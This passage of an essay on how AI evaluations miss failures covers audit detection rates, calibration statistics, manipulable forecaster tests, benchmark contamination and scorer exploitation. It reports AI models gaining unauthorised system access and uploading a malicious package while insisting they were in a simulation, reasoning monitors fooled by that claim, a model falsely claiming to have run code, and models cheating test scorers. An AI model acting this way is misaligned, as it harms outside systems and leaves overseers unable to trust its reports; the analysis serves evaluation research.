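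Audits can also miss a failure because it is rare. If a failure would appear in one audit transcript in 10,000, the chance that it appears at least once in 2,100 transcripts is 1 − 0.9999²¹⁰⁰, or about 19%. An audit of that size would therefore miss it about 81% of the time, even if the reader recognised every failure in the transcripts.

One detection method has had some success with both kinds of behaviour. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) briefly train a model on examples of a suspected behaviour, changing only a small part of the model. A model that already has the behaviour should learn it more easily. The method distinguished seven smaller AuditBench models from the unmodified model they were based on. Kane and colleagues chose these seven because they already clearly showed their planted behaviour,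 which would tend to favour the method.

It also worked on two behaviours that nobody had planted. Google's Gemma 3 27B tended to express distress in long conversations, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B tended to claim that it had run code when it hadn't. When 5% of the trainable parameters could change, Qwen made such claims at 64% of the level it reached when all of them could. The figure was 0% for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an earlier search had not found in Qwen.

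This is encouraging evidence of transfer, but other researchers had already discovered both natural behaviours. The method needs examples of the behaviour it is meant to detect, so it cannot replace an auditor who has to guess what to look for. Kane and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not established its miss rate or false-alarm rate.

### Failures that nobody planted

AuditBench accidentally contained a natural failure. After the first round of audits, Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 transcripts for behaviour they had not planted. In about a fifth of them, the model finished its reply and then wrote the user's next message. A mistake in the training data caused this, so the researchers retrained the affected models and repeated their experiments. An auditing agent that reported this fault would have received no credit, because only finding the planted behaviour counted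 as a success.

Audits and targeted experiments find failures that nobody planted in released models. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which leading models sabotaged code or assisted fraud while acting as agents. Such case studies do not give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many failures the same methods missed.

An assessment that Anthropic published in September 2026 gives a clear example of a miss. It describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that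 it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't.

Anthropic says its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Earlier reports on Claude models had described milder forms of the same recklessness and biased reasoning, but the audits lacked a test with the right conditions. Anthropic had never run a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its permitted scope.

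When Anthropic later built such an exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. At that rate, three independent runs would have had a 99% chance (1 − 0.2³) of revealing the behaviour. More runs of the existing tests might never have revealed it. This calculation relies on hindsight, because Anthropic designed the exercise knowing what had gone wrong. Anthropic has also cautioned that evaluations like Petri are "only proxies for real-world misalignment".

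The incidents were also hard to find in existing records. Anthropic first used an AI agent to search for transcripts in which a model might have had internet access, scanned about 141,000 of them, and found three incidents. The search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth, which took place in January and went unnoticed until August.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial filter selected 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Finding all four is a weak positive control, because the search's designers already knew what those incidents looked like. Claude may also share the errors it was checking for, since the transcripts were its own. Anthropic's tests of new monitors that read a model's reasoning showed that they would have missed the Mythos 5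 incident, because they also accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation.

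## What can a calibration evaluation detect, and what does it miss?

A calibration evaluation tests for one particular failure, whereas an alignment auditor has to guess what might be wrong with a model. The failure is a mismatch between the probabilities a system gives and how often it is right. The evaluator asks the system a set of questions, records each answer and the probability the system gives that it is correct, and marks the answers against a key. If the system is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers to which it gave a probability of 70% will be right, and likewise for other probabilities.

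This design meets the sensitivity condition for overconfidence because the system states a probability before anyone marks its answer, and the answer key doesn't come from the system. If a system assigns 90% confidence to every answer but only 60% are right, the evaluator will find a 30-point gap that would be absent if 90% were right. Roxanne could not have found such a gap because she checked her fuel gauge's readings against the gauge itself.

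A calibration check can miss errors if it uses the same outcomes the developers used to set the probabilities. *One Goodness-of-Fit Test Is Not Enough* (Ebrahim, El-Kotory and Hussein, 2026) explains how this happens with logistic regression, a standard method for estimating risks such as a patient's risk of dying in hospital. Fitting the model makes the average predicted risk equal to the death rate among the patients in the data. Checking the average on those same patients will therefore show a perfect match, even if the model would predict twice as many deaths as occur at the next hospital. A check for risks that are too extreme overall will also pass on the original data, however the model performs on new patients. Data from new patients can reveal either error.

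### Three models with the same accuracy

Suppose three models answer the same 100 questions and each gets 60 right. Model A gives every answer a 60% probability of being right. Model B gives 90% to 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 30% to the other 50, of which 15 are right. Model C gives 95% to every answer.

A reliability diagram plots the proportion of correct answers against the stated probability, so a well-calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Model A has one point on the diagonal, at 60%, and Model B has two, at 30% and 90%. Model C has a single point far below the diagonal, because it stated a probability of 95% for answers that were correct only 60% of the time.

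The expected calibration error (ECE) summarises the diagram in one number. The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by stated probability and finds the absolute gap between the average stated probability and the proportion of correct answers in each bin. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. It is 0 for A and B and 0.35 for C.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lower score is better. Each of Model A's 60 right answers adds (0.6 − 1)², or 0.16, and each of its 40 wrong answers adds 0.6², or 0.36. The total is 24, so the average over the 100 answers is 0.24.

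In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split this score into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + base uncertainty.

To calculate miscalibration and resolution, we group the answers that have the same stated probability. Miscalibration is the average squared difference between a group's stated probability and its success rate. Resolution is the average squared difference between a group's success rate and the overall success rate, so it is high when the stated probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones. Base uncertainty is the overall success rate times the failure rate, here 0.6 × 0.4.

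| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Miscalibration | 0 | 0 | 0.1225 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Base uncertainty | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.3625 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities are useless for deciding which answers to double-check. If we want to detect an inability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, ECE misses it here, because Model A's ECE is zero. *Universal Inference for Testing Calibration and Specification of Mean Estimates* (Delong and Wüthrich, 2025) makes the same point about insurance. An insurer that predicts the average number of claims for every driver is calibrated, but it can't tell good drivers from bad ones.

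Model C's fault is easier to repair than Model A's. Replacing every 95% with 60% turns C into A, but no such replacement can turn A into Model B, because A gives the same number to its right and wrong answers.

The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, which means a model gets its best average score by reporting the actual probability that its answer is right. Lower scores are better. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, a model that reports 70% will score 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21, on average. If it reports 90%, it will average 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9², or 0.25. The ECE is not a proper scoring rule. A model can get a perfect ECE by reporting its overall accuracy for every answer, even if it can't distinguish the answers that are likely to be right from those that aren't.

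### Errors that cancel

Binning can hide errors. Suppose a model gives 62% to 50 answers, of which 40 are right, and 68% to another 50, of which 25 are right. It is underconfident by 18 points on the first group and overconfident by 18 on the second. But if one bin covers 60% to 70%, the average probability and the proportion of right answers in that bin are both 65%, so the ECE is 0. With bins five points wide, the ECE is 0.18.

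Narrower bins do not help when errors cancel among answers with the same stated probability. Suppose Model A states 60% confidence in every answer. Half of its 100 questions are about history, where it gets 45 of 50 right, and half are arithmetic, where it gets 15 of 50. It is 30 points underconfident in history and 30 points overconfident in arithmetic, but all the answers fall in the same bin, where its overall accuracy is 60%. The evaluator has to split the results by subject to find the problem.

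Medical statisticians often check risk models with the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which groups patients by predicted risk. Ebrahim and colleagues prove that such a test has almost no power to detect small errors that average out among patients with the same predicted risk. In simulations with 1,000 new patients, they gave the model three faults in how it used patients' characteristics, such as ignoring an interaction between two of them. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test detected these faults in 46% to 58% of the simulated data sets. A procedure that also used the characteristics detected them in 96% to 100%, with a false-alarm rate of about 5%.

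### How many questions does it take?

Even a perfectly calibrated model will show some miscalibration on a finite set of questions. If a model gives 60% to ten answers and each really has a 60% chance of being right, the proportion right will differ from 60% by about 12 percentage points on average. With 1,000 answers, the average difference is about 1.2 points. Narrower bins can expose errors that cancel out within wider ones, but they also add noise because each bin contains fewer answers.

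A calibration test has its own detection rate and false-alarm rate. The easiest miscalibration to detect is overconfidence on average. According to Ebrahim and colleagues, a test needs about 7.85*w*/*δ*² cases to detect an average gap of *δ* between stated probabilities and outcomes with 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate. Here *w* is the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over the stated probabilities, which is 0.16 for a model that always gives 80%.

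| Average gap | Questions needed for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 126 |
| 5 points | 503 |
| 2 points | 3,140 |
| 1 point | 12,560 |

Miscalibration that varies with the stated probability is harder to find. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *T-Cal*, worked out how the smallest detectable amount depends on the number of cases, *n*. They proved that no test can reliably detect a calibration error much smaller than a constant times

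*n*^(−2*s*/(4*s* + *K* − 1)).

Here *K* is the number of possible outcomes, and *s* measures how smoothly the gap between stated and true probability changes as the stated probability changes. When *s* is 1, the gap can't change by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the stated probability. If *s* is 1 and we care only whether each answer is right or wrong, *K* is 2 and the formula becomes *n*^(−0.4). Halving the smallest detectable error then takes about 5.7 times as many cases, compared with four times for an average gap. If we want the probabilities of all four options in a multiple-choice question to be calibrated, *K* is 4 and it takes about 11 times as many. Since the constant is unknown, we can use the formula to work out how the number of cases grows as the error shrinks, but not how many cases a particular evaluation needs.

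Their test, also called T-Cal, comes close to this limit. It sorts the stated probabilities into two bins, then four, then eight and so on, and subtracts an estimate of the gaps that chance would produce. It reports miscalibration if the remaining gaps are too large for any of these bin counts. A test with a fixed number of bins can't match this, because it misses errors that alternate and cancel out within a bin, however many cases it has.

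The smoothness assumption is essential. Without it, a model's answers might be right 90% of the time when it gives 71.1% and 50% of the time when it gives 71.2%, with the pattern alternating too finely for any sample to reveal. Lee and colleagues prove that if the gap between confidence and accuracy only has to be continuous, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate can detect miscalibration at most 5% of the time in the worst case, even with a calibration error of 0.1 and however many cases are tested. In that worst case, the test result has a likelihood ratio of 1. They acknowledge that evaluators generally have to assume smoothness, because it depends on the true probabilities, which nobody knows.

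Experiments with T-Cal on image classifiers also show why a low ECE is not enough to establish good calibration. Two classifiers were recalibrated with the same method and tested on the same 8,000 images. T-Cal detected miscalibration in the one with an ECE of 0.62%, but not in the one with an ECE of 1.13%. Passing the test does not show that the second classifier is well calibrated.

A calibration test can miss a small error even with a very large sample. Delong and Wüthrich simulated car-insurance customers who make 0.075 claims a year on average, with predictions 10% too close to that average. For example, a driver whose true rate was 0.175 had a predicted rate of 0.165. With 50,000 customers, a standard test had a power of only about 0.6, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of about 0.4/0.95, or 0.42. When the predictions were 30% too close to the average, the test detected the error reliably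 with more than 10,000 customers.

These numbers do not carry over directly to language models, because claims are rare and the typical error in the harder case was only about 0.0035 claims a year. A language model that is overconfident by 10 percentage points is much easier to catch. But an evaluation with a few hundred questions can't show that a model's calibration is accurate to within a point or two.

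### How well calibrated are language models?

Language models are usually overconfident, but the degree varies widely. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, April 2025) reported that these two models had much lower calibration errors than their predecessors on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 more recent models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. These covered spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the average for someone who guesses among the four options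 and always gives 25%.

The benchmark uses the Brier score to measure calibration, but the score also depends on accuracy and resolution, as Murphy's split shows. Model A is perfectly calibrated, yet its score of 0.24 is worse than the guesser's 0.1875. A score worse than the guesser's therefore doesn't establish that a model is miscalibrated. Flash-Lite's score of 0.367 does establish this, because base uncertainty can't exceed 0.25 and resolution can only lower the score. At least 0.117 of the score must come from miscalibration, which corresponds to a typical gap of at least 34 points between confidence and accuracy.

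Test-takers with different abilities can also get similar scores. A human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105, almost the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the human got 70.5% of the answers right and Gemini 82.7%, so their base uncertainties were about 0.208 and 0.143. The human's probabilities improved on the base uncertainty by 0.103 and Gemini's by only 0.040, which means the human was better at judging which answers to trust.

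ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini, was not the best calibrated. The tie at 0.103 is weak evidence for this, especially with only 200 questions. By the rule above, a set of that size would have an 80% chance of detecting an average gap of 8 points if the model always gave 80%. For one of the four question types, with 50 questions, the figure is 16 points. The scoring of refusals is another complication. A model that declined to quote a book, usually because of copyright, received a random answer and a confidence of 25%, which is a perfectly calibrated guess.

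*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) reports a preregistered test of 11 models from 2025 and earlier on six sets of questions. The models' average confidence was 88%, and 79% of their answers were right. They were overconfident on difficult logic questions from a law-school admission test, but nearly all of them were underconfident on easier science and reading questions. Psychologists have long observed this "hard-easy effect" in people. It arises whenever confidence changes too little with difficulty. For example, a model that is 80% confident in every answer will be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.

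One of the six sets, LifeEval, avoids much of the noise in ordinary calibration tests. The model is given a person's sex and an age they have already reached, guesses their age at death, and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Michael and colleagues calculate the true probability from US life tables, so they can compare the model's probability with that figure rather than with a single right or wrong answer.

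On LifeEval, the five models marketed as reasoning models had an average confidence of 53.5% and an average true probability of 54.2%. The six chat models averaged 66.5% and 52.8%. Here too, an average can hide errors that cancel out, since the reasoning models also tended to become more overconfident as the questions got harder. On the hardest questions, where the guess had to be within a year, all the models together averaged 34.2% confidence and a 9.6% true probability. Claude Haiku 3's confidence hardly changed with difficulty, so its overconfidence rose almost exactly as fast as its chance of success fell.

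Chat models gave round numbers for their confidence in 91% of cases. This makes their calibration easier to test, because an evaluator can examine all the answers given at 80% confidence together, and all those at 90%, without assuming that accuracy changes smoothly between the two levels.

Training a model to follow instructions can make its calibration worse. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six open models before and after such training, using MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They took each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the four options. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 63% to 69%, but its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.066 to 0.167 when it was used as a chat model. Gemma 3 4B's ECE rose from 0.062 to 0.421. Across the six models,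 ECE rose by an average of 0.158.

The result also depends on how the evaluator asks for the probability. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed the trained models identical answers, either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. Average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, depending on how they measured it. Presenting answers as the user's lowered the ECE, and they recommend this as a simple remedy. However, they asked about all four options for each question, so three-quarters of the answers were wrong, and any change that lowered confidence in all answers would have lowered the ECE. The benefit may be smaller for the answers a model would choose itself.

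### When the questions change

A calibration result applies to the mix of questions used to measure it. In the earlier example, Model A was perfectly calibrated on equal numbers of history and arithmetic questions. If someone used it only for arithmetic, 30% of its answers would be right instead of 60%. The hard-easy effect suggests that changes in difficulty cause similar problems, with a model that seems well calibrated on moderately difficult questions becoming overconfident on harder ones.

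Developers can improve calibration by training a model to give better probabilities or by adjusting them afterwards. Evidence is mixed on whether these improvements carry over to new subjects. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models' confidence on mathematics and tested it on science and general-knowledge questions. Its method had a lower ECE than the best existing method of its kind on two of the three new question sets, but the paper says calibration on unfamiliar subjects "remains challenging".

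*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a version of its method that had a low ECE on the kind of questions used to develop it, but did worse than the model's unadjusted probabilities on a different kind of mathematics question. An evaluation on the original questions would have ranked the wrong method higher. A second version was more robust, with an ECE of 0.08 after a change of language, compared with 0.14 for the unadjusted probabilities.

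By contrast, *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) reports that changing the question set had only a marginal effect on its method, which adjusts confidence during a conversation. The researchers developed the method on trivia questions and tested it on other factual questions, including a set about science. This is a smaller change than from mathematics to general knowledge, which may explain the better result.

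Medical risk models have similar problems. Ebrahim and colleagues tested a model that predicts survival in intensive care on the patients used to develop it, on similar new patients and on a different group of patients, and reached a different conclusion each time. Their first test on the different group missed an error in how the model treated certain kinds of patients, which they found only after correcting the larger errors and testing again.

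### Questions without known answers

The main limit of calibration testing is that it needs questions with known answers, but people often want a model's confidence on questions that nobody can yet answer. This difference probably matters, because a known answer may have been in the model's training data, and because questions that someone has managed to answer are likely to be easier on average. If the hard-easy effect extends to unsolved questions, calibration measured on solved ones will make a model look more trustworthy than it is.

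Calibration on an unsolved question can be measured only once the question is answered. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra on questions that were unsolved when it gave its probabilities. In August 2026 they asked the model to list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving, and to give a probability for each. They removed 13, including some that were already solved and some that were badly stated. The model then worked on the remaining 87 for about three weeks. Its solutions were confirmed by proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, although some of the proofs took certain geometric facts as given.

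The model's average probability was 61.7%, and it solved 9 of the 87, or 10.3%.

| Stated probability | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 |

The ECE was 0.513 and the Brier score 0.351. With the table's rows as groups, miscalibration accounts for about 0.27 of the Brier score and base uncertainty for 0.09, while resolution lowers it by 0.01. If the model had given every problem 10%, its Brier score would have been about 0.09. The probabilities were still somewhat useful for choosing which problems to work on. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least 75%, and 5 of the other 70. With only nine successes, part of this difference could be luck.

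This comparison with the benchmarks is imperfect, because predicting whether one can solve a problem differs from judging an answer one has already given. The model might also have solved more problems with more time. In addition, it selected only problems that it gave at least a 50% chance of solving. Such a list tends to include problems whose difficulty the model underestimated, so Khaitan and colleagues' result probably exaggerates how overconfident it would be on conjectures that someone else picked. But a mathematician who asks the model for promising problems would get a list selected in the same way, so the 10% success rate is the relevant one for that use.

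## Can a system pass without having the property being tested?

A forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can almost certainly pass a calibration test, whatever the weather does. Such a forecaster is a system that passes without having the property being tested, which is knowledge of the true probabilities. This result comes from a branch of game theory about experts who know how a tester will judge them.

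Dawid set out the test in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). Every day the forecaster gives a probability of rain for the next day, and the tester compares these forecasts with the weather over a long run. His theorem implies that an expert who knows the true probabilities will pass in the long run. But he also pointed out that a forecaster who always gave the long-run frequency of rain would pass, like Model A in the last section.

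A calibration test does catch many poor forecasters. Foster and Vohra (2011) quote Philip Tetlock's figures in *Calibration* on pundits who made ten-year forecasts between 1985 and 2005. Optimists gave rosy scenarios a probability of 65%, and 15% came true. Pessimists gave bleak scenarios a probability of 70%, and 12% came true. These pundits were presumably not trying to pass a calibration test.

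Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, showed that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass a calibration test, which compares stated probabilities with observed frequencies. The forecaster has to pick each number partly at random, because any fixed rule fails for some sequence of weather. For example, it might rain on exactly those days when the forecast is below 50%, and every forecast would then be wrong by at least 50 points. Randomising helps because the weather can depend on past forecasts but not on a random draw that hasn't happened yet. Foster and Vohra proved that some way of randomising brings the stated probabilities as close as we like to the observed frequencies, for every possible sequence of weather. According to Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, several journals rejected the paper without review on the grounds that the result "cannot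 be true".

### Why randomising works

Hart's proof treats forecasting as a game against a "rainmaker" who chooses the weather. Suppose first that the forecaster knows the rainmaker's strategy, which may be random. Each day the forecaster can work out the probability of rain and round it to the nearest 10%. Rounding adds an error of at most 5 points, and over enough days luck adds less than another 5, so the calibration error stays below 10 points.

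So for every strategy of the rainmaker, the forecaster has a reply that passes. Having a reply to each strategy doesn't ordinarily guarantee a single reply that works against all of them. But in a game of this kind, if both players have finitely many options and can randomise, the forecaster does have such a strategy, by John von Neumann's minimax theorem. It passes against every rainmaker, including one whose strategy the forecaster doesn't know.

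Hart also shows that *N*³ days are enough to guarantee an average calibration error of at most 1/*N*. By this bound, 1,000 days are enough to keep the error within 10 percentage points, but keeping it within one point could take a million days, or about 2,700 years.

The minimax proof shows only that such a strategy exists. Pomatto's lecture slides, *Calibration and Approachability*, give a simple one for a forecaster who says only 25% or 75%. The forecaster passes only if it rains on at least half of the 75% days and at most half of the 25% days. Suppose the record after 100 days is as follows.

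| Forecast | Days | Rainy days | Needed to pass | Error in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 40 | 16 | at least 20 | 4 |
| 25% | 60 | 32 | at most 30 | 2 |

The forecaster now randomises in inverse proportion to the errors, saying 25% with probability 4/6 and 75% with probability 2/6. This works because the sum of the squared errors, currently 4² + 2² = 20, then rises by only 0.25 on average, whether or not it rains. If it rains after a forecast of 25%, the smaller error grows to 2.5 and the sum becomes 22.25. If it rains after a forecast of 75%, the larger error shrinks to 3.5 and the sum becomes 16.25. The average, weighted by the two probabilities, is 20.25. If it stays dry, the sums are 18.25 and 24.25, and their weighted average is also 20.25.

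So whatever the weather does, the sum rises by a quarter per day on average. If one of the forecasts has no error, the forecaster uses that one, and the sum rises by no more than a quarter. After 10,000 days the expected sum is at most 2,500, so the errors will typically be no more than about 50 days in 10,000, or 0.5%. The forecaster uses only the record of past forecasts and outcomes. Similar strategies work with finer forecasts.

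### Harder tests of forecasters

Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests*, call a test manipulable if someone can choose theories at random so that the chosen theory will probably pass whatever happens. The likelihood ratio of a pass is then close to 1 between an expert and an ignorant forecaster who uses this strategy, because both will probably pass. A pass can still be evidence against the kind of ignorance Tetlock's pundits showed.

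Making the calibration test stricter does not solve this problem, although it can catch some mistakes. Suppose the weather repeats a pattern of two dry days and two wet ones. A constant forecast of 50% is calibrated overall, and also on odd and even days separately. But it always rains after two dry days, so checking only those days would reveal the mistake. Foster and Vohra describe a result showing that a forecaster can satisfy any countable list of such checks at once, including every check that a computer program could carry out.

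Other kinds of test have the same weakness. In one of Pomatto's examples, the tester has a benchmark theory that gives some probability to every sequence of ten wet or dry days. The forecaster announces a theory before the ten days begin and passes if that theory gave the actual sequence a higher probability than the benchmark did. An ignorant forecaster can pick one of the 1,024 sequences at random, declare it impossible, and raise the benchmark's probability for each of the others by the same small proportion. The forecaster then passes unless the excluded sequence occurs, so the probability of passing is 1,023/1,024.

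Alvaro Sandroni proved a general version in 2003. If a test ends after a fixed number of days and fails a forecaster who reports the true theory at most 5% of the time, whatever that theory is, then an ignorant forecaster can pass it with 95% probability. On a one-day test, the forecaster can say 50%, because a test that failed this forecast in either kind of weather would fail an expert at least half the time when the true chance was 50%. For longer tests, the proof resembles Hart's. Whatever random process produces the weather, someone who knew it could pass with 95% probability by reporting it. By a minimax theorem, the ignorant forecaster can therefore choose a theory at random in a way that passes with the same probability against every process.

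More data doesn't stop an uninformed forecaster from passing if forecasters report only the next day's probability. In *Many inspections are manipulable*, Shmaya (2008) lets the tester see an infinite sequence of forecasts and outcomes. An uninformed forecaster can still pass any test that a true expert always passes, as long as the test belongs to the "Borel" class, which includes any test someone could plausibly use. Mathematicians can prove that exceptions exist outside this class, but only by using the axiom of choice.

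Keeping the test secret may not help much either. Foster and Vohra point out that a forecaster can treat a secret test as a random choice among known tests, and that a mixture of tests that rarely fail true experts also rarely fails them. This assumes that the forecaster can guess how likely each test is. Olszewski and Sandroni show that the game may have no equilibrium when forecaster and tester choose at the same time and neither can anticipate the other. In their example, a forecaster who anticipates the tester's choice can pass with a probability close to 3/8, but a tester who anticipates the forecaster's choice can limit this to 2/8.

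### Tests that ignorant forecasters fail

Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future‐Independent Tests*, conclude that non-manipulable tests must use predictions about events that may never occur, specifically predictions that depend on data not yet observed when the tester rejects the forecasts.

Pomatto illustrates this with swans. A forecaster must state in advance the probability of every possible sequence of white and black swans. The tester then finds a number *n* such that, under the forecaster's own theory, the chance that the first *n* swans are all white and a black one appears later is less than 5%. The forecaster fails if that happens. If the theory is that each swan independently has a 1% chance of being black, *n* is 299, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%.

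An expert who knows the true theory fails the test less than 5% of the time. An ignorant forecaster can choose at random from a list of theories, each refuted by a black swan after its own number *n* of white ones. But a long enough run of white swans followed by a black one refutes every theory on the list, so no random choice is safe against every sequence.

This gives the tester only weak protection, though, because that sequence may never occur. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, constructed a test that an ignorant forecaster fails on a much larger set of sequences, in a topological sense of "large". But their 2008 paper on strategic manipulation proves that the forecaster can pick any number of days beforehand and be nearly sure to avoid failing for that long. Also, for any given probability distribution over sequences, some random strategy passes on a set of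 sequences that has nearly all the probability. A non-manipulable test could thus take longer to expose an ignorant forecaster than anyone will wait.

A second solution is to accept that some true experts will fail. If the tester knows that one of two theories is true, and the two make sharply different predictions, an ignorant forecaster can only guess and will fail about half the time. This test works because the tester has ruled out every other theory, so an expert would fail if one of the excluded theories were true. Olszewski and Sandroni show that a much weaker restriction can also work, such as excluding theories whose daily forecasts stay too close to 50%.

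In Stewart's *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing* (2009), the tester makes forecasts too. The expert passes only if the expert's forecasts give what happened a higher probability than the tester's do, and keep differing from the tester's by enough. Suppose the tester forecasts a 50% chance of rain every day and the expert forecasts 70%. If it rains on 70 days out of 100, the expert's forecasts give the actual weather about 3,700 times the probability that the tester's do (1.4⁷⁰ × 0.6³⁰). If it rains on only 50 days, the expert's forecasts give it about one six-thousandth of the tester's probability.

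The requirement to disagree prevents an ignorant forecaster from gambling until slightly ahead and then copying the tester forever. An ignorant forecaster is now certain to fail, according to the tester's own beliefs about the weather. A true expert can fail only if the tester's forecasts quickly converge on the truth without help, in which case the expert wasn't needed. Feinberg and Lambert (2011), in *Mostly Calibrated*, obtained a similar result with a test based on calibration. This approach is probably the most attractive single-forecaster solution, although its verdict still requires unlimited data.

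The third solution compares rival forecasters. *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) proves that a simple test can identify which of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, to any desired precision and in a fixed, finite time. The tester needs no prior knowledge and no predictions about events that didn't occur. An ignorant forecaster can't predict what the informed one will say, and so can't stay close to those forecasts. The guarantee applies only if one of the two is informed, and the test could still pick a winner if neither is.

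### Why a fixed set of questions is different

These theorems don't show that a language model can pass the calibration evaluations in the last section without being able to estimate its own accuracy. The ignorant forecaster passes by correcting errors as they appear, which requires making forecasts in sequence and getting feedback on each outcome. A model that answers 500 questions without seeing the answer key gets no feedback, so it can't correct its overconfidence during the test.

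Feedback also matters for the honest expert. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, show that forecasters who learn every outcome before the next forecast should always expect to be calibrated. Without feedback, they should expect this for a set of similar events only if they regard the events as independent. Suppose that 100 questions all depend on who wins one election, and each candidate has an even chance. A forecaster who gives 50% to every question is right to do so, but the answers will be either all "yes" or all "no". Anyone without inside knowledge will have a calibration error of 50 points on average, whatever numbers they choose, so neither half of Foster and Vohra's result holds here.

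Developers usually know a fixed benchmark's scoring rule and sometimes its questions, so the remaining assumption, that the test is known, often holds. They can also reintroduce feedback by measuring a model, adjusting it and measuring it again on the same questions. The final version may then look calibrated only on those questions.

### Exposure to test material

A language model can pass without having the property being tested, even without acting strategically, if it has already seen the answers. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks in which a model must repair real software, and automated tests check whether the repair works. The software and its repairs are public, so they can end up in a model's training data. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark and concluded that it was no longer useful for measuring coding ability.

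OpenAI's audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. This causes misses, because a model can pass by recalling a repair it could not have worked out. The audit also found that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems it covered had flawed tests that reject correct solutions, which causes false alarms.

OpenAI found flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems it audited, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems (16%). The 59.4% rate can't be generalized to the whole benchmark because OpenAI audited problems that models often failed to solve, and flawed tests are one reason models fail. The audit doesn't show how many of the other 362 problems are flawed.

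The two faults can also cancel out in the total score. Suppose a model can solve 300 of the 500 problems. It has already seen 100 of the 500, including 40 that it couldn't otherwise solve, and passes all 100. On the remaining problems, flawed tests reject 40 of its correct repairs. Its score is 60%, which matches its true ability, although 80 of the verdicts are wrong. Fixing only the flawed tests would raise the score to 68% and make it less accurate.

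Evaluators can look for signs that a model saw the test problems in training by comparing its results on old problems with its results on problems written after its training data was collected. If the model does much better on the old ones, memory is a likely explanation, but the new problems may be harder. An older model whose training data predates both sets can serve as a control, since it can't have seen either set in training.

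### Exploiting the scorer

A model can also pass a problem it has never seen by exploiting the scoring procedure, for example by writing code that detects the test and returns the expected answer. The model then gets credit for a task it hasn't done.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the model's cheating.

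A model's score depends on how the evaluator counts runs in which it cheats. Suppose a model honestly completes 40 of 100 tasks, honestly fails 40 and cheats on 20. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator leaves out those runs, and 60% if cheating counts as success. Leaving them out assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the others. If it cheats mainly on tasks it can't do, 40% is closer to its real ability.

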